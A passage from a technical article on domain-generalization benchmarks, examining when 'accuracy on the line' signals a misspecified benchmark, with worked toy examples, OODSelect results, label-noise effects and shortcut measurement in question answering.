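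Their formula also gives the point at which the two predictors have equal error, which they did not test. If the non-causal features are unrelated to the causal one and contribute variance $V$ in training, the mean squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2V$ for the predictor that uses all the features and $1 + s^2V$ for the one that uses only the causal feature. The causal predictor has the lower error when $s$ is below one half, so the correlation again has to lose more than half its strength but does not have to reverse.

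### Why the line should disappear

Accuracy on the line has a formal definition, which Salaudeen and colleagues restate in their later paper on aggregation. For some slope $a$ and tolerance $\epsilon$, every model $f$ must satisfy

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. The line is perfect when $\epsilon = 0$. In the benchmark paper, Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the well-specified shifts with perfect accuracy on the line have measure zero.

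If we describe each possible shift with a few numbers, such as how much a spurious feature weakens and how much noisier it gets, then each shift is a point in a space. A set of shifts has measure zero if it takes up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Exceptions may exist, but a shift drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one.

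The two-feature model helps explain why. In this model, a shift can change the spurious feature's strength and its noise level. A classifier that uses only the domain-general feature has the same accuracy in both domains, so any perfect line must have a slope of 1. Every other linear classifier must then keep its accuracy too, including one that uses only the spurious feature and one whose two features cancel out in training. This is possible only if neither the strength nor the noise level changes, which means there is no shift. Miller and colleagues got their line from a different kind of shift, which weakens all the features in the same proportion. Under such a shift, no feature loses more predictive value than the others, and the models keep the same accuracy ranking.

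The theorem covers only perfect lines, and no real benchmark has one. If the definition allows some scatter, the well-specified shifts that meet it can have nonzero volume. A tight upward line is therefore a reason to suspect that a benchmark is misspecified, but a measured correlation of 0.9 does not prove it.

### Which datasets fall on the line

Salaudeen and colleagues then examined image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a benchmark suite built around shifts that occur in real use, such as a change of hospital. They found that most of the leading datasets still show accuracy on the line, and they cataloged the few that they consider well-specified. They also applied their test to CivilComments, a dataset of about 2 million online comments that models classify as toxic or not. According to Stanford HAI, they concluded from this test that spurious correlations are a concern for language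 models too.

The later aggregation paper, which Salaudeen wrote with colleagues at MIT, gives correlations for the standard splits of several of these datasets. The researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, varying the pretraining, the starting weights, the training settings and the architecture, from AlexNet (2012) to modern vision transformers. They kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%. Their main measure is Pearson's $R$ between the probit-transformed ID and OOD accuracies, and they count values above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. They also computed Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the models rank.

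| Dataset | Domain held out | Models trained | Pearson $R$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CivilComments | one demographic group | 710 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | LabelMe collection | 4,200 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Terra Incognita | camera location 46 | 2,980 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays | a fifth hospital system | 1,800 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
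| PACS | sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

By the 0.3 rule, all of these splits are on the line, but their rank correlations vary more. On VLCS, Pearson's $R$ is 0.95 but the rank correlation is only 0.61. This could happen if some badly trained models fail in both domains, which raises $R$, while the good models rank somewhat differently in each domain. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under either measure. Still, someone using a benchmark to choose between two good models needs to know their order, and on several of these datasets ID accuracy predicts the order much less well than one would expect from $R$.

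The Camelyon17 result is surprising because Miller and colleagues had listed the dataset as an exception to the pattern. Both findings can be right if the newer set of models covers a wider range of ID accuracies, since scatter among the best models then matters less. Conclusions about a benchmark can therefore depend on which models the researchers trained.

Nastl and Hardt found in 2024 that, on tabular data, models using all available features generalized better than models restricted to causal ones. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps and found that the relation between many non-causal features and the label barely changed across domains. In the 2025 paper's terms, tests like these are probably misspecified. Machlanski and colleagues also found that features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in a task about income, were often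 among those that shifted most. A feature classed as causal is therefore not necessarily domain-general, so anyone applying the definition has to check which features are stable before deciding what $f_{\text{dg}}$ may use.

### Averages and worst groups

The same test data can give opposite verdicts depending on how models are scored. In the toy case, suppose that the test domain is identical to the training domain, so $q = 0.9$ and the slope is 1. If we score each model only on the images whose color does not match their label, a model that follows color with frequency $w$ gets $0.75(1 - w)$ of them right, and the slope against ID accuracy becomes $-5$. Relying on color lowers accuracy on these images, but they make up only a tenth of the data, so average accuracy still rises.

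The same thing may be happening on CivilComments, where $R$ is 0.98 for the whole held-out set even though Salaudeen and colleagues consider spurious correlations a concern there. However, worst-group scoring does not always weaken the linear correlation. Miller and colleagues still found an almost perfect one when they scored satellite-image models on the worst-performing region of the world. A worst-group score reveals a shortcut only if the groups separate the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails, and a region can be hard for many other reasons.

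### Advice for benchmark users

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that benchmarks with it are "inappropriate in a variety of settings, including medical diagnosis and bias detection." He added that they contain no spurious correlations that models should ignore. They can still contain spurious correlations that a model gains by using, as in the toy case at $q = 0.8$.

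Besides the absence of a line, someone choosing a dataset needs evidence that a predictor built on stable features would do well on it, as the grayscale model did on Colored MNIST. If a test domain is so unlike the training data that every model scores close to chance, the plot shows no upward trend, but the domain-general predictor does no better than the other models, so the benchmark doesn't test robustness to spurious correlations.

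They also warn against averaging results across datasets. Averaging can obscure differences even within one dataset. The usual Colored MNIST average combines one well-specified split with two misspecified ones, and TCRI's lead over ERM was more than four times as large on the well-specified split as on average. Averaging over the many datasets in DomainBed would dilute such a difference further.

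Choosing models by an evaluation that does not resemble the intended use can reinforce reliance on shortcuts, so Salaudeen and colleagues' third recommendation is to consider other selection criteria. In the toy case, a developer who picks the model with the best ID accuracy always picks the one that follows color most. Selecting models by other criteria remains the hard part in practice, as the weak results of TCRI's own selection rule showed.

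For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change the data without any action by the experimenter. A pandemic can change which patients come to a hospital, how sick they are and how staff examine them. That could break a link between a disease and some incidental mark on an X-ray without changing the visible signs of the disease in the lung. Researchers can set $q$ to any value in a synthetic dataset, but with a natural intervention they have to measure how far the correlation moved, and it may not have moved far enough.

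## How far can accuracy on the line be trusted as a sign of a bad benchmark?

In the benchmark paper, Salaudeen and colleagues treat a rising line as a warning that a benchmark does not penalize shortcuts. They also state that when a shift does reveal reliance on spurious features, accuracy on the line "disappears." There appear to be no direct published replies to the critique, but simple calculations and related experiments show that the inference can fail both ways, since a well-specified split can produce a line and memorized label noise can break one.

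### A line on a well-specified split

The toy case with shape and color gives a counterexample, which again does not come from the paper. In the earlier version, all models read shape equally well and differed in how often they followed color. Suppose instead that every model follows color half the time, and that models differ only in $s$, how often they get the label right from shape. Color is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test domain ($q = 0.1$), so

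$$\text{ID} = 0.45 + 0.5\,s, \qquad \text{OOD} = 0.05 + 0.5\,s.$$

As $s$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, ID accuracy rises from 70% to 82.5% and OOD accuracy from 30% to 42.5%, so the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. Yet the split is well-specified, because the best training predictor follows color and scores 10% in the test domain, where a model using only shape would score 75%. The only sign of this problem is the 40-point gap between ID and OOD accuracy.

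Real models differ in both skill $s$ and reliance on color $w$. If $s$ and $w$ vary independently around averages of 0.65 and 0.5, the two accuracies rise together when the standard deviation of $s$ exceeds about three quarters of that of $w$. The direction of the plot therefore depends on how much the models vary in skill relative to how much they vary in reliance on color.

The theorem still holds. The formal definition of accuracy on the line requires one line to fit every possible model, and no rising line fits both a model that uses only color (90% ID, 10% OOD) and one that uses only shape (75% in both). But a real plot contains only models that somebody trained, so a line is good evidence of misspecification only if those models differ enough in how much they rely on shortcuts.

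The models that Salaudeen and colleagues trained for the aggregation paper span more than 35 architectures, but the paper lists no training methods designed to suppress shortcuts, so thousands of models could still share much the same shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a more diverse set of models revealed other patterns on some real datasets. Where researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they could add models that can't use it, such as grayscale models, which can't use color.

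### Noisy labels can reverse the line

A downward slope doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ID and OOD accuracy can become negatively correlated when models memorize wrong labels and the data have many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.

A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, has to use accidental patterns in the nuisance features because the relevant features aren't enough. These patterns may do little harm on new data from the training domain, but a shift in the nuisance features can change the model's predictions.

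For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues give three sufficient conditions. The classifier uses $m$ nuisance features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The average shift pushes against those weights, by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight. Finally, the examples must lie close enough to the decision boundary for the push to carry them across, which means that the largest score $C$ of any positively classified example is at most $\tau\gamma m$. If the features shift independently with spread $\sigma$, the probability that the shift flips the classification of such an example is at least

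$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

For example, let $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 12.5$. The bound is then 79% with 50 nuisance features and 99.9% with 100. More training data can make the problem worse because it adds wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features, a larger noisy training set raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

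An ideal learner would ignore the nuisance features in this simulation. The best training predictor would then also be the best domain-general predictor, so the split is misspecified even though its plot slopes downward. The failure comes from memorization rather than from a correlation that held in training but not later.

Sanyal and colleagues' main image experiment is less clear-cut because it also contains a shortcut, an artificial link between the object shown and the region of the world. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images of 30 kinds of object with this link, and tested them on the original test set, which lacks it. Without label noise, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With a noise probability of 0.5, they moved in opposite directions among models that fitted the training labels perfectly. Among models that did not fit them perfectly, the correlation was positive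 again, though weaker.

Noise alone did not reverse the line, so memorization mattered. Sanyal and colleagues report that the reversal in their image data needed both the noise and the shortcut. The noiseless result is also relevant to the first problem, because a line appeared even though the training data contained a deliberate shortcut that the test data lacked.

On Colored MNIST, they found that the correlation also changed from positive to negative as the noise increased. The noise may also have made the split well-specified, because color helps an ideal learner only if shape alone can't determine the label.

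### Searching for the examples that break the line

In the aggregation paper (NeurIPS 2025), which Koyejo did not co-author, Salaudeen and colleagues study benchmarks that show accuracy on the line overall. They ask whether models with higher ID accuracy do worse on some of the test examples. They search for such examples with OODSelect, a method that needs no information about what the shortcut might be.

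It starts from a table $Z$ with a row for each of $N$ models and a column for each of $d$ OOD examples. The entry $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. A vector $\mathbf{s}$ of zeros and ones marks the chosen examples, so model $i$'s accuracy on them is the average of $Z_{ij}$ over the chosen $j$. The aim is to pick $S$ examples for which this accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy, after the probit transform. There are far too many subsets to check, so OODSelect lets each entry of $\mathbf{s}$ take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

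$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The second term keeps the subset near the desired size. The search is not guaranteed to find the best subset, and a subset with a negative correlation may not exist. If, on every example, better models were at least as likely as worse ones to be right, no subset could reverse the trend.

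A search over so many examples could also fit the quirks of particular models. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and measured the correlations on the last 20%. That leaves about 140 test models for CivilComments and 840 for VLCS. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset that they count as having an inverse line (Pearson's $R$ of −0.3 or lower).

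| Dataset | Size of subset | Share of OOD data | Pearson $R$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
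| PACS | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The evidence is strongest for chest X-rays and CivilComments. A smaller X-ray subset of 30,000 images has a correlation of −0.99 by either measure. For CivilComments, $R$ returned to 0.98 at the next size they tried, 50,000 comments, so the true limit lies between that size and the previous one.

PACS offers little support because its $R$ of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17. The rank correlation is positive for both PACS and hospital 5, so models with better ID accuracy still tended to rank higher on these subsets. The conclusion for these two subsets therefore depends on the choice of measure.

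Salaudeen and colleagues also chose X-ray examples using some families of architecture and tested the choice on others. The correlation weakened, but their conclusion stood. The pattern did not hold for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and were tested without any training on these datasets. Those models had correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected examples, possibly because they had never learned the shortcuts in the ID data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling the models robust, because both sets of images may have been new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

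OODSelect evaluates held-out models on the same images it selected. The results therefore show that the pattern carries over to new models, but not that a fresh sample of X-rays would contain a similar subset of the same size.

### What a large subset means

Salaudeen and colleagues' results refine the earlier verdict on these benchmarks by showing that a dataset can be on the line as a whole while models with higher ID accuracy do worse on a large part of it. They argue that a correlation can be spurious even if it helps on average, because average performance is too narrow a standard. For example, a model that links occupation with gender may score well wherever the same bias exists and still fail the people who don't fit the pattern.

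However, a subset can be much larger than the share of examples that a shortcut harms. Suppose the test domain in the toy case is identical to the training domain ($q = 0.9$), and the 22.5% of images where color gives the right label and shape the wrong one are removed. On the remaining 77.5%, a model that uses only shape scores 96.8%, one that uses only color scores 87.1%, and accuracy falls steadily as reliance on color grows. This subset is as large a share as the one for chest X-rays, even though there is no shift and color gives the wrong label where shape gives the right one on only 7.5% of all the images. Most of the subset is images that every model gets right. They make the subset larger without weakening the correlation, which measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far.

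A large inverse subset therefore doesn't show that the new domain caused the problem. Running OODSelect on held-out data from the training domains would be a useful control.

Another worry is that the search might simply collect difficult or mislabeled examples. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that models misclassified most often, and report a near-zero correlation on them. Random subsets generally kept the positive correlation of the full data. They also tried the images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, but these did not reproduce the strong negative correlations either.

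The comparison with the most misclassified examples rules out difficulty better than it rules out wrong labels. An example that every model gets wrong can't produce a correlation in either direction, and in most datasets the smallest subsets of the most misclassified examples have a correlation of exactly 0.00. But in a two-class task, a model gets credit for a mislabeled example only by making a mistake, so better models tend to score lower on it. At hospital 5, the 2,500 most misclassified images have a rank correlation of −0.74, while the OODSelect subset of the same size has one of +0.26.

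At least one of these datasets, VLCS, may have wrong labels. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) discarded 12.4% of it because so many of the images that matched their labels poorly turned out to be mislabeled.

For chest X-rays, there is independent evidence that the selected images have something in common. The share labeled "no finding" is almost the same in the subset as in the full data (39% and 38%), but pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, are more common in the subset (68% and 61%). The patients' sex and race and the presence of support devices also differ significantly. The support devices recall the chest tubes in Koyejo's example, but a difference in frequency does not prove that the models used them as a cue. For ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe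 what set the selected images apart. The answers, such as frost and motion blur for Terra Incognita, were too inconsistent to be conclusive.

### Other reasons why ERM is hard to beat

One explanation for why specialized methods seldom outperform ERM is that benchmarks are misspecified. Another, related explanation is that different benchmarks contain different kinds of shift. OoD-Bench, a 2022 study, separated diversity shift, where the test domain has features absent in training, from correlation shift, where familiar features have a new relation to the label. A method designed to remove spurious correlations has an obvious advantage only under correlation shift. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that a later benchmark, NICO++, also measured two kinds of shift and showed that earlier datasets covered a narrow range.

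Pretraining is another possible explanation. Most current methods start from a network that has already learned from a huge collection of images, which may include pictures much like those in the test domain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warned that the usual procedure may leak information about the test data. If the network can already recognize the test images, a specialized method has little left to improve.

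Teterwak and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on five DomainBed datasets, using methods that start from CLIP. For each test image, they first found the most similar picture among 400 million pretraining images. This similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. They then measured how closely CLIP, before any further training, matched the image to a text containing the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". This alignment score predicted accuracy after training on the source domains much better. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones.

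They split the test images at a score of 0.21 into well-aligned and poorly aligned sets. On the well-aligned set, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain itself. On the poorly aligned set, every method did poorly, and the recent method CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of two older ones.

This finding explains how benchmark scores can rise without methods getting better at learning from the source domains. It explains less about why the methods tie with ERM. On the poorly aligned images, methods had plenty of room to improve, but none did. DomainBed's original comparison also predates CLIP, so these experiments can't directly account for its results.

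A third possibility is that the stable features exist and would help, but are too hard to find. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves that this can happen if a related search problem is intractable. In its construction, one combination of a few features, hidden among many others, predicts the label in every domain. Another feature equals $\mu_e Y$ plus noise, where $\mu_e$ changes with the domain, so its link to the label is unstable. Exhaustive search can find the stable combination from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve the related search problem. The construction needs only two domains, so the difficulty does not come from having too few of them.

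The proof concerns worst cases, but simulations showed a similar gap. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy in picking out stable features. The variety of the domains also matters. In a linear model with $d$ features in total, $k$ stable ones and $E$ domains, the number of examples needed per domain grows as

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

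where $\gamma$ now measures how much the spurious features differ between domains. Halving that difference quadruples the data required. The paper suggests that DomainBed's shifts are subtle and spread over many features, which would make them hard cases. That is an interpretation, which its experiments did not test.

We could distinguish this explanation from misspecification by testing a model that uses only stable features. It would beat ideal ordinary training if the features are merely hard to find, but not if the benchmark is misspecified. The grayscale model settles the question for Colored MNIST by beating both ERM and IRM. Most of DomainBed has no equivalent model, because nobody knows which features of a photograph are stable across all the benchmark's domains.

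### Measuring shortcuts directly

Researchers who already know some of the shortcuts can check a benchmark without relying on the line. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) did this for question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a given text. They ranked popular models trained on the SQuAD dataset, along with some of their own, by accuracy on five other datasets that researchers use as OOD tests.

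They then ranked the same models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those it could solve and those it could not, and measured how much each model's accuracy dropped from the first group to the second.

The OOD datasets differed widely in how well they reflected models' reliance on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the ranking of models by accuracy with their ranking by shortcut reliance. It is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on only half. It was above 0.8 for TriviaQA and 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. For ID accuracy on SQuAD it was 0.70, higher than for the last two. Despite the high correlation for NewsQA, choosing the most accurate model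 on it could mean choosing one that relied 23% more on shortcuts than the least reliant model, and the same was true for NaturalQuestions.

The ID result also shows why a rising line can be ambiguous. Among these models, higher ID accuracy usually went with less reliance on the known shortcuts. The original toy case was the reverse, since models there gained ID accuracy by following color. Even on a test that penalizes shortcuts, models like these could produce a rising line because the better ones are more skilled and more robust.

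Štefánik and colleagues also found that the OOD datasets share shortcuts with SQuAD. A model trained on TriviaQA lost about 15% of its accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts stopped working, compared with 3% for one trained on SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA was the best of the five at ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts, so a dataset can be useful for detecting a shortcut even if models trained on it learn that shortcut.
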